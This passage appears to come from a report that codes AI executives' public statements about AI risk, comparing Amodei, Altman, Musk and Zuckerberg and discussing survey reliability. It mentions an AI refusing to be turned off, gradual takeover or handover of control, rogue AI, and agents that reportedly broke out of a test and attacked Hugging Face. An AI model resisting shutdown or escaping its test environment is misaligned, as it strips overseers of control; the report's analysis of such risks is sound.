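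Other critics think his warnings serve Anthropic. Quartz reads the January essay as a "positioning statement" that presents Anthropic as the only company worrying publicly about the technology it is racing to build. The Decoder reports that some critics accuse the company of stoking fears to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* objects that he treats the commercial race as a force of nature, even though leaders like him choose to take part in it.

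Some of Amodei's proposals would help Anthropic. Export controls on chips hold back its Chinese competitors, and a rich company can afford mandatory testing more easily than a poor one. But his June proposal would require tests only for models above a threshold of computing power, which should spare most small firms, and it would let the government block Anthropic's own releases. In September he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators much the same access as employees, whether or not its rivals did the same.

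Marketing is a particularly poor explanation for Amodei's warnings about AI companies, because telling customers that a model's maker may become too powerful gives them a reason to buy elsewhere. A warning that the model could help terrorists at least implies that it is powerful. Warnings about AI companies may still win trust, so they don't prove that he is sincere.

### His risk profile by date

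The September levels come from his summary of the risks and his argument for slowing down.

| Text | Comes first | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration | Feared holder of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate testimony, July 2023 | Misuse | 2 | 3 | 2 | Foreign adversaries |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | Misalignment | 3 | 3 | 3 | China, democracies, other autocracies, AI companies |
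| *Policy on the AI Exponential*, June 2026 | Misuse | 3 | 3 | 3 | Governments and companies |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | Misalignment | 3 | 2 | 2 | Authoritarian governments |

The rise in Amodei's misalignment score from 2 to 3 probably reflects a real change. In 2023 he described loss of control as distant, and by September 2026 he was worried about the next 6 to 12 months. Some coders might keep the June score at 2, because he wrote then that a threat to humanity would arise only in extreme cases.

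The fall in his misuse score from 3 to 2 is much less informative. Amodei mentions cyberattacks and bioterrorism only briefly in the September essay and calls all the risks on his list serious, which meets the definition of a 2. A coder who read the lower score as a change of mind would conclude that he became less afraid of bioterrorism in the same month that Anthropic reported disrupting attempts to use its models for biological weapons research.

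## Sam Altman: how the dangers he names have changed

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, put rogue AI first in 2015 and misuse first in July 2025. By September 2026 he was warning of loss of control and concentrated power, and no longer listed misuse. He rarely explains such changes, and his lists are far shorter than Amodei's essays, so a coder has to judge whether his beliefs changed or he just included different dangers in the limited space of each list.

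### From rogue machines to authoritarian states

Altman wrote two blog posts about AI in 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI. In the first, which *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* reprints, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. He thought a machine might remove people to get resources they were using, rather than out of hatred, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. His level for misalignment is 3.

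In the second post he asked governments to guard against malevolent people who might use AI to wreck financial markets or air traffic control, and against an "accident" in which a system acts unpredictably. He expected the first serious dangers to involve people and machines working together, which merits a 2 for misuse. The virus doesn't count towards that score, because he didn't say AI would help anyone make it.

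His best-known warnings of 2023 are grave but vague. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that the bad case was "lights-out for all of us", and that in the short term he worried more about "an accidental misuse case". In May he signed the statement on extinction risk, which Bove (2023) covered in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*. He also told the Senate that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". These warnings all fall under "unspecified". "Accidental misuse" doesn't count as misuse because the codebook uses that word only for deliberate harm.

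Altman warned much more clearly about power concentration in a July 2024 Washington Post article. According to Fortune (2024), he called control of AI the "urgent question of our time" and warned of authoritarian nations or movements that would "use AI to cement and expand their power". The article scores 3 for power concentration, with foreign states as the feared actor. Futurism's *A Warning?* describes a blog post from early 2025 in which he again warned of authoritarian governments, which might use AI for mass surveillance of their own people. He added that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up".

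### Three categories at the Federal Reserve

At a Federal Reserve conference on bank capital on 22 July 2025, an audience member asked Altman what kept him up at night. He described "three sort of scary categories", according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025).

In the first, a "bad guy" gets superintelligence before the rest of the world can defend itself. Altman imagined an adversary of the United States designing a bioweapon, taking down the power grid or emptying bank accounts. In the second, an AI system refuses to let people turn it off. He said this was "less of a concern to me than the first category", though very grave if it happened. In the third, models "kind of accidentally take over the world" because people increasingly rely on them and understand them less.

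Misuse gets a 3. Misalignment, which covers the other two categories, gets a 2 because Altman ranked AI refusing to be switched off below misuse and called the gradual version "quite scary". A second coder could defend a 3, since Altman named all three categories as things that keep him awake. Power concentration isn't on the list, although a year earlier he had called control of AI the urgent question of the time.

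The list also left out ordinary fraud, which he had discussed earlier in the same conversation. When the moderator asked about impersonation, he said it "terrifies" him that some banks still accept a customer's voice as proof of identity, and he predicted a "significant impending fraud crisis". His three categories are about superintelligent attackers and powerful models. The omission of a danger from one of his lists is therefore weak evidence that he doesn't fear it.

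### Giving control away

In the accidental takeover that Altman described, people hand over control by approving every step, rather than being overpowered. The system may do exactly what they ask. The codebook also classifies this passive loss of control as misalignment.

Altman gave the bankers an example from chess to explain the handover. For a while after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a person and a computer working together could beat either one alone. Then the computers improved until the person only made the team worse. He imagined a president who can't understand the advice of "ChatGPT-7" but can't do better than follow it, and an OpenAI chief executive who puts the model in charge of the company. Even if each decision to defer were correct, he said, society would have moved much of its decision-making to a system it doesn't fully understand.

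Suppose an electricity company lets an AI system balance its grid for twenty years. The system never disobeys, nobody seizes control, and the off switch works. But the engineers who knew how to balance the grid by hand have retired, so the company can't take back control without blacking out the country.

Alignment research reduces the risk of a takeover, but it could speed up a handover, because people will defer sooner to a system that reliably gives good advice. Preventing a handover is more likely to involve keeping people in practice and leaving some decisions to them. In a note on OpenAI's aims, Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that they want AI to help people make better decisions and don't want to automate everything, according to TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. That aim is consistent with a fear of handover, though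 it is easy for a company to promise.

Coders still need to check whether the speaker thinks the loss of control is permanent. Altman told the bankers that some young people won't make any decision without consulting ChatGPT. They can stop, so that worry goes under "other". The president who defers to ChatGPT-7 fits misalignment better, with a note that people gave control away. Altman described the power as passing to the model, so the example isn't coded as power concentration, even though his company would train ChatGPT-7 and so have great influence over the president.

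### The two dangers of 2026

In mid-September 2026, days after Amodei's essay on pacing AI development, Altman wrote on X that there were "two ways AI progress could go very badly and that we must avoid". The first was that people could "lose control of the future to AI", which he called unacceptable. The second was that one person or company could use a very powerful AI to "impress their worldview onto everyone else", with results that "could be extremely dystopian". NDTV's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Shares 2 Ways AI Progress Could Go Very* quotes these lines and reports that he also worried about one country gaining too much power.

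TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* reports that Altman named the same two dangers on Raj Shamani's podcast in late 2026. The first is that "we intentionally or accidentally sort of cede control of the future" to far more capable systems "and we can't get it back". The second is that "one person or company or country gets way too powerful relative to everybody else".

Both dangers get a 3. On the podcast, the first danger is a handover because people give up control themselves, whether they decide to put AI in charge or drift into it. "We can't get it back" also meets the codebook's condition that the loss be permanent. The September post doesn't explain how people would lose control. Its remedy, keeping alignment ahead of capabilities, fits a takeover better than a handover, so the coder should note that the form of the loss is unclear.

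Altman thinks that fear of losing control of AI can lead to the concentration of power. In August he told the podcaster David Senra that many people are so nervous about losing control of AI that they "feel a need to protect the world", and SiliconANGLE reports that he worries this could leave most people without a voice. Carl would make the same complaint about Ruth's handful of guarded laboratories. In his September posts, Altman called for a "narrow middle path" between the two dangers.

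### What a list of two can't show

In the September posts, Altman wrote that there were two ways AI could go very badly. He didn't rank them above other risks, but *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) and *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) both did.

If an interviewer does ask for "the two biggest risks", the coder can infer even less from the answer about the risks the speaker leaves out. Someone who fears misalignment, misuse and power concentration equally has to drop one, and if he chooses at random, he'll drop misuse a third of the time. When he does, his shares of attention will be 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the same as those of someone who thinks misuse is a myth. The question also makes even someone who considers AI nearly harmless name two risks, so the coder should take the level from how he describes each risk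 and ignore the fact that he named it.

Altman's description of his two dangers is grave enough to justify a 3 for each. For misuse, the September list supports only "missing".

In an interview with Politico in October, Altman acknowledged that AI could contribute to hacking, fraud and other misuse, but said that society should accept some harm in exchange for its benefits, according to Khaama Press' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says AI Benefits Justify Accepting Some Risks*. Forster (2026), in *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*, called this message "chilling". The remark resembles the codebook's example of a score of 1, in which the speaker expects some scams and plans to deal with them. But a person can tolerate more fraud and still be terrified of a bioweapon, and in this remark Altman did not take back what he told the bankers.

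OpenAI was meanwhile treating misuse as a serious problem. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra is its first model at the Critical level for cyber risk. Axios reported that month that OpenAI would limit the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, which makes most sense as a precaution against misuse. But the rating measures what the model can do, and those skills would be just as dangerous in a system acting on its own. The rating is also a company decision, so it should be recorded separately from Altman's statements. It makes low concern about misuse less plausible for Altman, but it isn't enough to code his level of concern.

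### Belief, events or audience

Altman expressed fear of concentrated power before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In 2024 he warned about authoritarian states. In February 2026 he argued that concentrating advanced AI in one company or nation could create long-term global risks, as Business Today's *AI for all* (2026) reports. Between 2024 and 2026, his concern widened from authoritarian governments to include companies.

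The attack explains his greater emphasis on loss of control much better, because he put that danger first after the attack but not in two earlier interviews. In September 2025, he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that the real danger was how people chose to use AI, according to Capacity Media's *Sam Altman warns of AI misuse, criticises Musk in wide-ranging interview*. A month later, he was more worried about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover, according to the summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.

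Altman's remedy also changed in a way that fits the attack. The agents broke out during a test, and one of the models involved was still unreleased, according to The New Indian Express. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman wrote in September that older safety frameworks had focused on releasing finished models. He wrote that OpenAI now prepares "safety cases" before large training runs, which are written arguments that the planned work is safe enough to go ahead. He accepted that such measures would make progress slower and more expensive.

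Other events also happened too close together for us to separate their effects. Amodei had just published his essay, and two former Anthropic researchers had warned publicly about extinction. The New Indian Express reported that Anthropic had disclosed attempts to misuse its models the week before, so misuse was in the news when Altman left it out. He may have done so because the argument that weekend was about how fast to build AI.

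The audience may account for some of the differences, since it is natural to tell bankers about an enemy who empties bank accounts. Altman's statements to Congress differ more sharply. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by Mowshowitz, reproduces a comparison by Peter Wildeford, according to which Altman proposed an agency to license powerful AI systems in 2023 but dropped that position at a hearing early in Donald Trump's second term. Mowshowitz complains that Altman behaved at the later hearing as if AI had no major downsides. Yet within about two months Altman was telling the Federal Reserve that the world wasn't taking his warnings about biology and cyberattacks seriously. It seems more likely that he wanted different things from each audience than that his beliefs changed so quickly.

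The best test would be to ask him the Federal Reserve question again, in the same words and before a similar audience. If misuse still came first, the September list would look like a product of that month's debate. It would also help to compare what he tells different audiences in the same week. Two days after the conference, *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported on his interview with the podcaster Theo Von, in which he repeated a line he had used with the bankers, that "no one knows what happens next". One shared line proves little, but coding both full transcripts could show which fears he adds or drops for a popular audience. Private emails or board minutes from before and after the July attack would be better evidence still, because he would have had less reason to please an audience.

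### A powerful executive who warns of power

One objection to Altman's warning about concentrated power is that he has so much of it himself. On Shamani's podcast he said that OpenAI had the most users, the best brand and the best "stack", from chips and data centres to models. TechRadar sees a tension between that boast and his stated dislike of concentrated power. Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence* points out that OpenAI keeps its models closed.

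Altman replied on the podcast that it is "much better for the world for there to be multiple AI efforts" that compete and take slightly different approaches. He has also said that no one person, himself included, should be trusted with AI, and that "the board can fire me", according to Fast Company Middle East. The board fired him in November 2023, but he returned within days.

Competition is a reasonable answer to the fear that one company will rule everyone else. If three companies offer equally good models, none can dictate terms to a hospital that can switch to another. But competition doesn't address LeCun's fear of control by a few companies, and he would count OpenAI among them. It may also increase the other danger Altman names, because a company that falls behind has a reason to skip safety work. Altman acknowledged this in September when he wrote that competitive pressure should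 never "justify recklessness".

The warning also suits OpenAI's business, because Altman's remedy for concentrated power is wide access to AI, which OpenAI sells. In the Politico interview he rejected control by a single lab while contrasting his approach with Anthropic's, so the warning also works as criticism of a rival. Amodei's warnings about AI companies, including his own, are harder to explain as marketing. This doesn't make Altman insincere, but he risks little by repeating the warning.

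### His profile by period

"No level" in the table covers both silence and remarks too vague to grade.

| Period | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 blog posts | 3 (takeover) | 2 | No level |
| 2023 interviews and Senate testimony | No level | No level | No level |
| July 2024 to early 2025 | No level | No level | 3 (authoritarian states) |
| July 2025, Federal Reserve | 2 (takeover and handover) | 3 | No level |
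| August 2026 onwards | 3 (handover on the podcast; form unclear in September) | 1 (paraphrase only) | 3 (a person, company or country) |

The oddest result is the empty row for 2023, the year Altman spoke of "lights-out" for humanity. That remark might get his highest score on a single scale of concern, but it gives no cause, so it can't raise his level for misalignment, misuse or power concentration.

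The fall in Altman's misuse score from 3 to 1 is the least reliable change in the table. The 3 comes from an official transcript in which he described bioweapons and attacks on the power grid, and the 1 comes from a news agency's paraphrase of his remarks about hacking and fraud.

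## Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg: fear of power in a rival's hands

Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg have both warned, as Altman does, against letting one company control AI. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. The coding for either man is incomplete if it gives a high level for power concentration without recording whose power he fears. Musk's early warnings were about Google DeepMind, while those of Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, are mostly about labs that keep their best models closed. Critics suspect that both men object to concentrated power only when a competitor would hold it.

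### "One mind to rule the world"

Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the company's original nonprofit aim. The case made many of the founders' emails public, and *OpenAI email archives* collects them. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that if people were going to build AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he proposed a foundation that would own the technology and pursue "individual empowerment", but five people, including Altman, Musk and Gates, would decide how to use it for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

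In February 2016 Musk wrote to Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". If it won, he said, that would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". The statement merits a 3, but "one mind" could mean a machine (misalignment) or a person (power concentration). A September 2017 email supports the second reading. In it, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, reminded Musk that he was "concerned that Demis [Hassabis] could create an AGI dictatorship". The wording is theirs, so a coder should record it as a paraphrase of Musk's view.

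Musk was also competing with DeepMind for staff. The 2016 email is about salaries. Just before the remark about one mind, he warned that without the best people OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind".

Musk stated a broader principle that April, after a New York Times journalist asked him to respond to Zuckerberg, who had called Musk's fears about AI "hysterical". Musk said that AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and that he and others had created OpenAI for this reason. Taken literally, the principle also applies to Musk and his own companies.

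### Whether Musk sought control of OpenAI

In 2017 OpenAI's founders decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing and that a for-profit company could raise the money. OpenAI (2024) published emails from the negotiations to support its claim that Musk demanded majority equity, absolute control and the job of chief executive. OpenAI was fighting his lawsuit at the time, so a coder should trust the emails more than OpenAI's summaries of them. One summary quotes Musk as writing that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but omits the rest of his sentence, "but this will change quickly".

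The board rules Musk proposed would not have forced him to give up control, though he may have meant to. He could appoint four of the first seven directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold the other three seats. He wanted the board to grow to 12 members and probably to 16, when his four seats would give him 25% of the votes. But each new director would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors, or six of the first seven. Musk's appointees could therefore have rejected every newcomer and kept his majority indefinitely.

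Sutskever and Brockman objected on similar grounds. They wrote that although Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, the negotiation had shown them how important absolute control was to him. Musk had argued that their main power was their ability to leave. They replied that the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to build AGI, so their leaving would no longer restrain him. They shared his fear of a dictatorship under Hassabis and saw it as a reason to avoid "a structure where you could become a dictator". Nine minutes later, Musk told them that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

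Some of the evidence favours Musk. He wrote that if everyone else they invited onto the board opposed the founders, "we should probably lose". OpenAI also says that he later declined several offers of equity. But in early 2018 he proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, which he runs. The emails show that he wanted control at the start, but they don't show that he planned to keep it. He lost the lawsuit in May 2026, but that doesn't settle the question because the suit was about OpenAI's conduct.

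### Musk's fear of rogue AI

Musk's fear that humans will lose control of AI is easier to establish. He testified at the trial that he feared a "Terminator outcome" in which AI goes rogue and could "kill us all", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?*. This testimony scores 3 for misalignment. He has also put the chance that AI kills all humans at 10–20%. Amodei gave a similar figure in 2023, but for the much broader risk that AI "will go wrong".

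Musk seems to have had this fear before he had an AI company to promote. Readers' comments on the *OpenAI email archives* quote press accounts of his argument with Google co-founder Larry Page, which one biography dates to 2013. Page imagined many kinds of intelligence competing until the best won. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans. Musk has since said that OpenAI exists because Page didn't take AI safety seriously enough. If so, he feared Google's power partly because he thought Page might let the machines win. A coder should mark both fears and note the link.

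On 12 September 2026 Musk responded to Amodei's call for slower AI development with "Dario is right", according to Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (2026). The coder can record a slowdown as his remedy and the risk as "unspecified", because Amodei had named several dangers and Musk didn't say which he had in mind.

In *Dario Is Right*, Grech (2026) complains that Musk gave up nothing by making the endorsement. Altman at least promised to give independent evaluators the access Amodei proposed. Grech also points out that Musk founded xAI in 2023, the same year he signed a public letter calling for a pause in AI development.

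### Zuckerberg's balance of power

In the remarks that prompted Musk's April 2016 reply, Zuckerberg called the idea that AI is a huge danger "farfetched" and said AI was much less likely than disease or violence to cause disaster. His remarks score 1 for misalignment because he treats the danger as remote rather than impossible.

Zuckerberg had begun to worry about centralised AI by July 2025. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he promised everyone an AI system that would help them pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with unnamed "others in the industry", who he said wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work while people lived on "a dole of its output". A 2 for power concentration seems fair, because people would depend on whoever ran the system. A second coder might see only a warning about jobs and code it as "other".

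The letter also says that superintelligence will raise "novel safety concerns", which it does not specify, and that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open source". In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, Nolan (2025) took the remark as a sign that Meta might release fewer open models.

On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg set out a fuller argument in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases he deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to hacking and business. He thinks that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people's values conflict, and that safety depends on many systems checking one another. He wants to avoid power lying with a few "individuals, businesses, governments, or AI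 itself". Under the codebook, the first three count as power concentration and the last as misalignment.

Musk approved a very similar argument in March 2016. Brockman had drafted an answer for Wired saying that many AI agents of roughly equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check, and Musk replied, "Sounds good." Musk and Zuckerberg now differ much more over loss of control. Musk thinks rogue AI could kill everyone and supports a slowdown, while Zuckerberg expects wide distribution to keep AI in check.

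Zuckerberg's plan works only if no system gets far ahead of the others, and he acknowledges this difficulty. He writes that an AI improving its own efficiency might get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity. Such an AI, running on 1% of the world's AI computing power, would slightly outperform the other 99% combined. He suggests that several labs might reach this point at about the same time, and that labs should spend enough computing power on self-improvement to stay competitive while devoting most of it to people's own goals. But he also argues that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable", and a lead of that length could be enough for one system to get far ahead.

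He also reasons that if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will already have worked out how to align them with individuals' interests. But people can trust a system that later turns out to be misaligned. The agents might also fail to check one another because, as Amodei warned, models trained in similar ways may share the same fault. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* points out that access could also be universal but unequal. Zuckerberg proposes auctioning extra computing power, so a rich litigant could presumably buy more of the superintelligent lawyer's time than a poor one.

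Zuckerberg's essay scores a 2 for misalignment. He calls control over AI the "ultimate question" of the balance of power and accepts that losing it could put humanity in peril, but he objects to other developers' talk being "so filled with doom". The essay also scores a 2 for misuse, mainly because he wants urgent work to protect critical systems from hackers. He is less worried about biological attacks, which he says have been possible for decades but have rarely become a significant problem.

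The level for power concentration is 3. Zuckerberg writes that the "most dangerous scenario" for people keeping control of AI is leading labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, reasonably treat this as his main fear. But he also fears government tyranny, and he writes that falling behind in AI would almost certainly be a larger national security problem than any specific issue in its development. He therefore fears power in the hands of rival companies, governments in general and foreign states such as China.

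### Whether he accepts limits on his own company

The codebook lists the speaker's own company among the possible feared actors, but speakers seldom name it. A coder can test whether a speaker's fear extends that far by checking whether he accepts limits on his company's power. These limits should require the company to give something up, and someone else should be able to enforce them.

Suppose Carl proposes that no company may own more than 30% of the world's AI computing power. If his company owns 10% and his largest rival owns 40%, the rule doesn't require his company to give anything up, so his support is weak evidence that he would accept limits on himself. His support would be strong evidence if his own company owned the 40%.

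Zuckerberg partly passes this test. In the August essay he says that nobody, himself included, should be the "sole decision-maker" on how superintelligence is deployed. He is giving Meta's independent directors the authority to approve safety criteria for new models and to review whether each release meets them. But he acknowledges that Meta is "founder-controlled", and a founder with enough votes can usually replace directors who obstruct him. The directors' authority also covers only safety, so it wouldn't stop Meta from gaining too much power with safe models.

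He also promises a private mode in which even Meta couldn't see what people share with their agents. PPC Land points out that outsiders can examine the encryption, which would make this a firmer limit. His promise to devote most of Meta's computing power to serving people is much harder to check, because he gives no figure and no way to verify it.

Open release also places a real limit on Meta's power, because Meta can't recall a model once others have copied it. On the day of the essay, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of open models designed to run on a laptop (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Meta gives up less power by releasing small models than it would by releasing its strongest ones. In a September interview, Zuckerberg conceded that "it's not that everything we do is open source either", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding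 back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*.

Zuckerberg rejected an industry-wide slowdown on 15 September. He argued that each lab has enough reason to slow down when safety requires it, because users will avoid misaligned agents and companies are liable for the harm they cause (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Liability is a limit on Meta that courts can enforce, but it suits accidents better than power concentration, since a company that becomes dominant lawfully may owe nobody damages.

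Zuckerberg's example was Meta's decision to delay a Muse model "for several months to focus on safety and security". Given how much he values a two-month lead, the delay was probably a sacrifice, which makes his concern for safety more believable. But Meta imposed the delay on itself and could have ended it at any time. Meta also had an unreleased model during those months, and in the September interview Zuckerberg called it "quite dangerous" that some labs train more advanced models without releasing them. He could reply that delaying a model for safety isn't the same as keeping it permanently, but the labs he criticises could make the same argument.

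Musk does worse on this test. His 2016 principle would have limited every company, but a year later he proposed a board that he could have controlled for as long as he liked. His support for a coordinated slowdown counts slightly in his favour, because a slowdown would presumably restrict xAI too, but it would count for much more if he had made any commitment on xAI's behalf.

### Sincere and convenient at once

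Zuckerberg's critics treat his argument as a justification for Meta's plans. *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, a blog post, calls the August essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy". PPC Land points out that the essay never mentions advertising, which brought Meta $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026. PPC Land also asks whose goals a personal agent would serve when it encountered an ad Meta had sold. Meta could gain great influence by supplying agents to billions of people, and LeCun's fear of a few companies supplying everyone's assistants applies to Meta too.

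A warning that suits an executive's interests is poor evidence that he is insincere, because people also give such warnings when they believe them. His beliefs may also have shaped his business, since someone who thinks wide distribution makes AI safe has a reason to build products for billions of people. One commenter on the *OpenAI email archives* argues that sincere ethics and self-interest usually can't be sharply separated, because people tend to believe what suits them. Another suspects that without his complaint about Page, Musk would have found a different reason to build AI himself.

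Musk's attempt to gain control of OpenAI is also consistent with a sincere fear of DeepMind. If he expected Hassabis to become a dictator and trusted himself not to, taking control first would have seemed responsible to him. Sutskever and Brockman had no assurance that Musk wouldn't become a dictator himself. A coder should therefore leave the level at 3 but record that Musk mainly feared a rival, because someone who fears only his rivals' power may oppose limits on his own power that would protect everyone else.

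### The two profiles

| Speaker and text | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration | Feared holder of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, emails of 2016 | Missing | Missing | 3 | DeepMind; in principle, any one company or person |
| Musk, trial testimony, 2026 | 3 | Missing | Missing | None given |
| Musk, post on X, September 2026 | Unspecified | Missing | Missing | None given |
| Zuckerberg, remarks of 2016 | 1 | Missing | Missing | None given |
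| Zuckerberg, letter of July 2025 | Missing | Missing | 2 | Others in the industry |
| Zuckerberg, essay of August 2026 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Rival labs, governments, foreign states |
| Zuckerberg, post and interview, September 2026 | 1 | Missing | 2 | Labs that withhold models |

Zuckerberg probably scored lower in September because his texts were shorter, not because he had changed his mind. In the post he discussed misaligned agents mainly as products that customers would reject, while in the essay he had room to consider humanity losing control.

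The evidence for Musk's score of 3 on power concentration is ten years older than the evidence for his 3 on misalignment. In December 2018 he wrote to the other founders that humanity's future was "unfortunately" in someone else's hands, but the name is blacked out in the published email. Neither his testimony nor his September post shows whether he still fears concentrated power or, if so, whose power he fears.

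## Whether people who fear one AI risk fear the others

Elon Musk's fear of Google's power seems to have grown partly out of his fear of rogue AI. If most people who fear one of these risks also fear the others, a single concern scale is much easier to defend. Pairs like Ruth and Carl, who share a score but have opposite fears, would be rare, and researchers would learn nearly as much from one general question about worry as from three separate ones.

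There are good reasons to expect the fears to go together. All three usually rest on the belief that AI will become very powerful. Someone who thinks it will stall as a moderately useful writing tool has little reason to expect a takeover, an AI-designed plague or an AI-run dictatorship. A cautious temperament could also raise all three fears at once. Combining the fears into a single score also averages out some of the error in three uncertain codings, and it suits decisions where the source of the danger hardly matters, such as how much a government should spend on AI safety overall. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, answered critics of its surveys with a similar point, saying in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that different concerns "all add together as an emphasis to be careful".

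### How closely the fears would have to go together

The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, *r*. It is 1 if two fears have a perfect linear relationship and rise together, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if they have a perfect linear relationship but one falls as the other rises. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one fear that the other accounts for, which is 36% when *r* is 0.6 and 4% when *r* is 0.2.

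Suppose a survey asks people to rate misalignment, misuse and power concentration, puts the three ratings on a common scale and adds them up. If *r* is the average of the three correlations between pairs of fears, the reliability of the total is:

reliability = 3r / (1 + 2r)

Reliability estimates how well the total from the three questions would correlate with a total from three other, equally good questions. If the average correlation between the questions is 0.2, reliability is 0.6 / 1.4, or about 0.43, which is too low for most purposes. If the average is 0.6, reliability is 1.8 / 2.2, or about 0.82, which most researchers would consider good.

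But high reliability doesn't prove that the questions measure one thing, because the formula uses only the average correlation. Suppose misalignment and misuse correlate at 0.9, but power concentration correlates with each at only 0.45. The average is still 0.6 and the reliability is still 0.82, yet power concentration shares only about 20% of its variation with either other fear.

Adding questions can hide the problem further. For six questions, the formula becomes 6r / (1 + 5r). Suppose three questions are about rogue AI and three are about concentrated power. Questions within each set correlate at 0.8, and the two sets are unrelated. The average correlation over all 15 pairs is 0.32, which gives a reliability of 0.74. Many researchers would accept that figure, even though the total score mixes two unrelated fears.

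Factor analysis is a better test. It estimates the smallest number of hidden variables that could produce the observed correlations. If general worry about AI were the only link between the three fears, the correlation between any two would equal the product of their correlations with general worry. For example, if fear of misalignment correlated with general worry at 0.9 and fear of misuse did at 0.8, the two fears would correlate with each other at 0.72.

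For this test, a survey needs several questions about each fear, so that researchers can check whether one hidden variable explains the answers about as well as three do. A single rating of each fear gives only three correlations from which to estimate three unknowns, and one hidden variable can nearly always fit those correlations exactly.

### What surveys of experts have measured

No published study appears to report the correlation between people's levels of concern about misalignment, misuse and power concentration. Several surveys come close, but each lacks something needed to calculate it.

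*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) reports the results of an August 2020 survey of researchers in AI safety and governance. Of the 135 invited, 75 replied. They were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or something else, was the cause. Three scenarios involve misaligned AI: one system rapidly becomes able to dominate the world, many systems learn to seek influence, or systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people want. The other two are deliberate misuse and a war made worse by AI. The survey had no separate scenario for power concentration.

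The median answers for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, but individuals disagreed widely. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. When a reader asked whether belief in one scenario went with belief in another, Clarke posted the coefficients and said they showed only weak correlations between some scenarios.

The survey's question removed most of what a single scale measures, so this result is only weak evidence against one. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 40% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe and Ben thinks there is a 4% chance. Both say that, if it happens, there is a 50% chance that misalignment is the cause and a 25% chance that misuse is. Their answers to the survey are identical, but Ann's overall probabilities are 20% for misalignment and 10% for misuse, while Ben's are 2% and 1%. A single score would show that Ann is ten times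 as worried about both.

The six answers also have to add up to 100%, so raising one means lowering others. If all six vary equally, their average correlation has to be −0.2, whatever people believe. Clarke thought the correlations might also have been stronger if the survey hadn't told people to skip any scenario they had considered for less than an hour.

A more recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covers power concentration. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing each other's anonymous ratings and reasons. In late 2025, 272 experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they rated. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths or more than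 $100 billion in losses.

Power centralization ranked fourth of the 24 risks, with an average severity of 3.47 out of 5 if governments and companies took no new precautions. The top three risks, which included weapons and cyberattacks, each scored 3.49. The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for power centralization and about 17% for misalignment. So they took power centralization about as seriously as the other two fears. None of the 200 companies in MIT's study of corporate documents acknowledged it, however. The power centralization category is broader than power concentration in the codebook, because it includes unfair distribution of AI's benefits.

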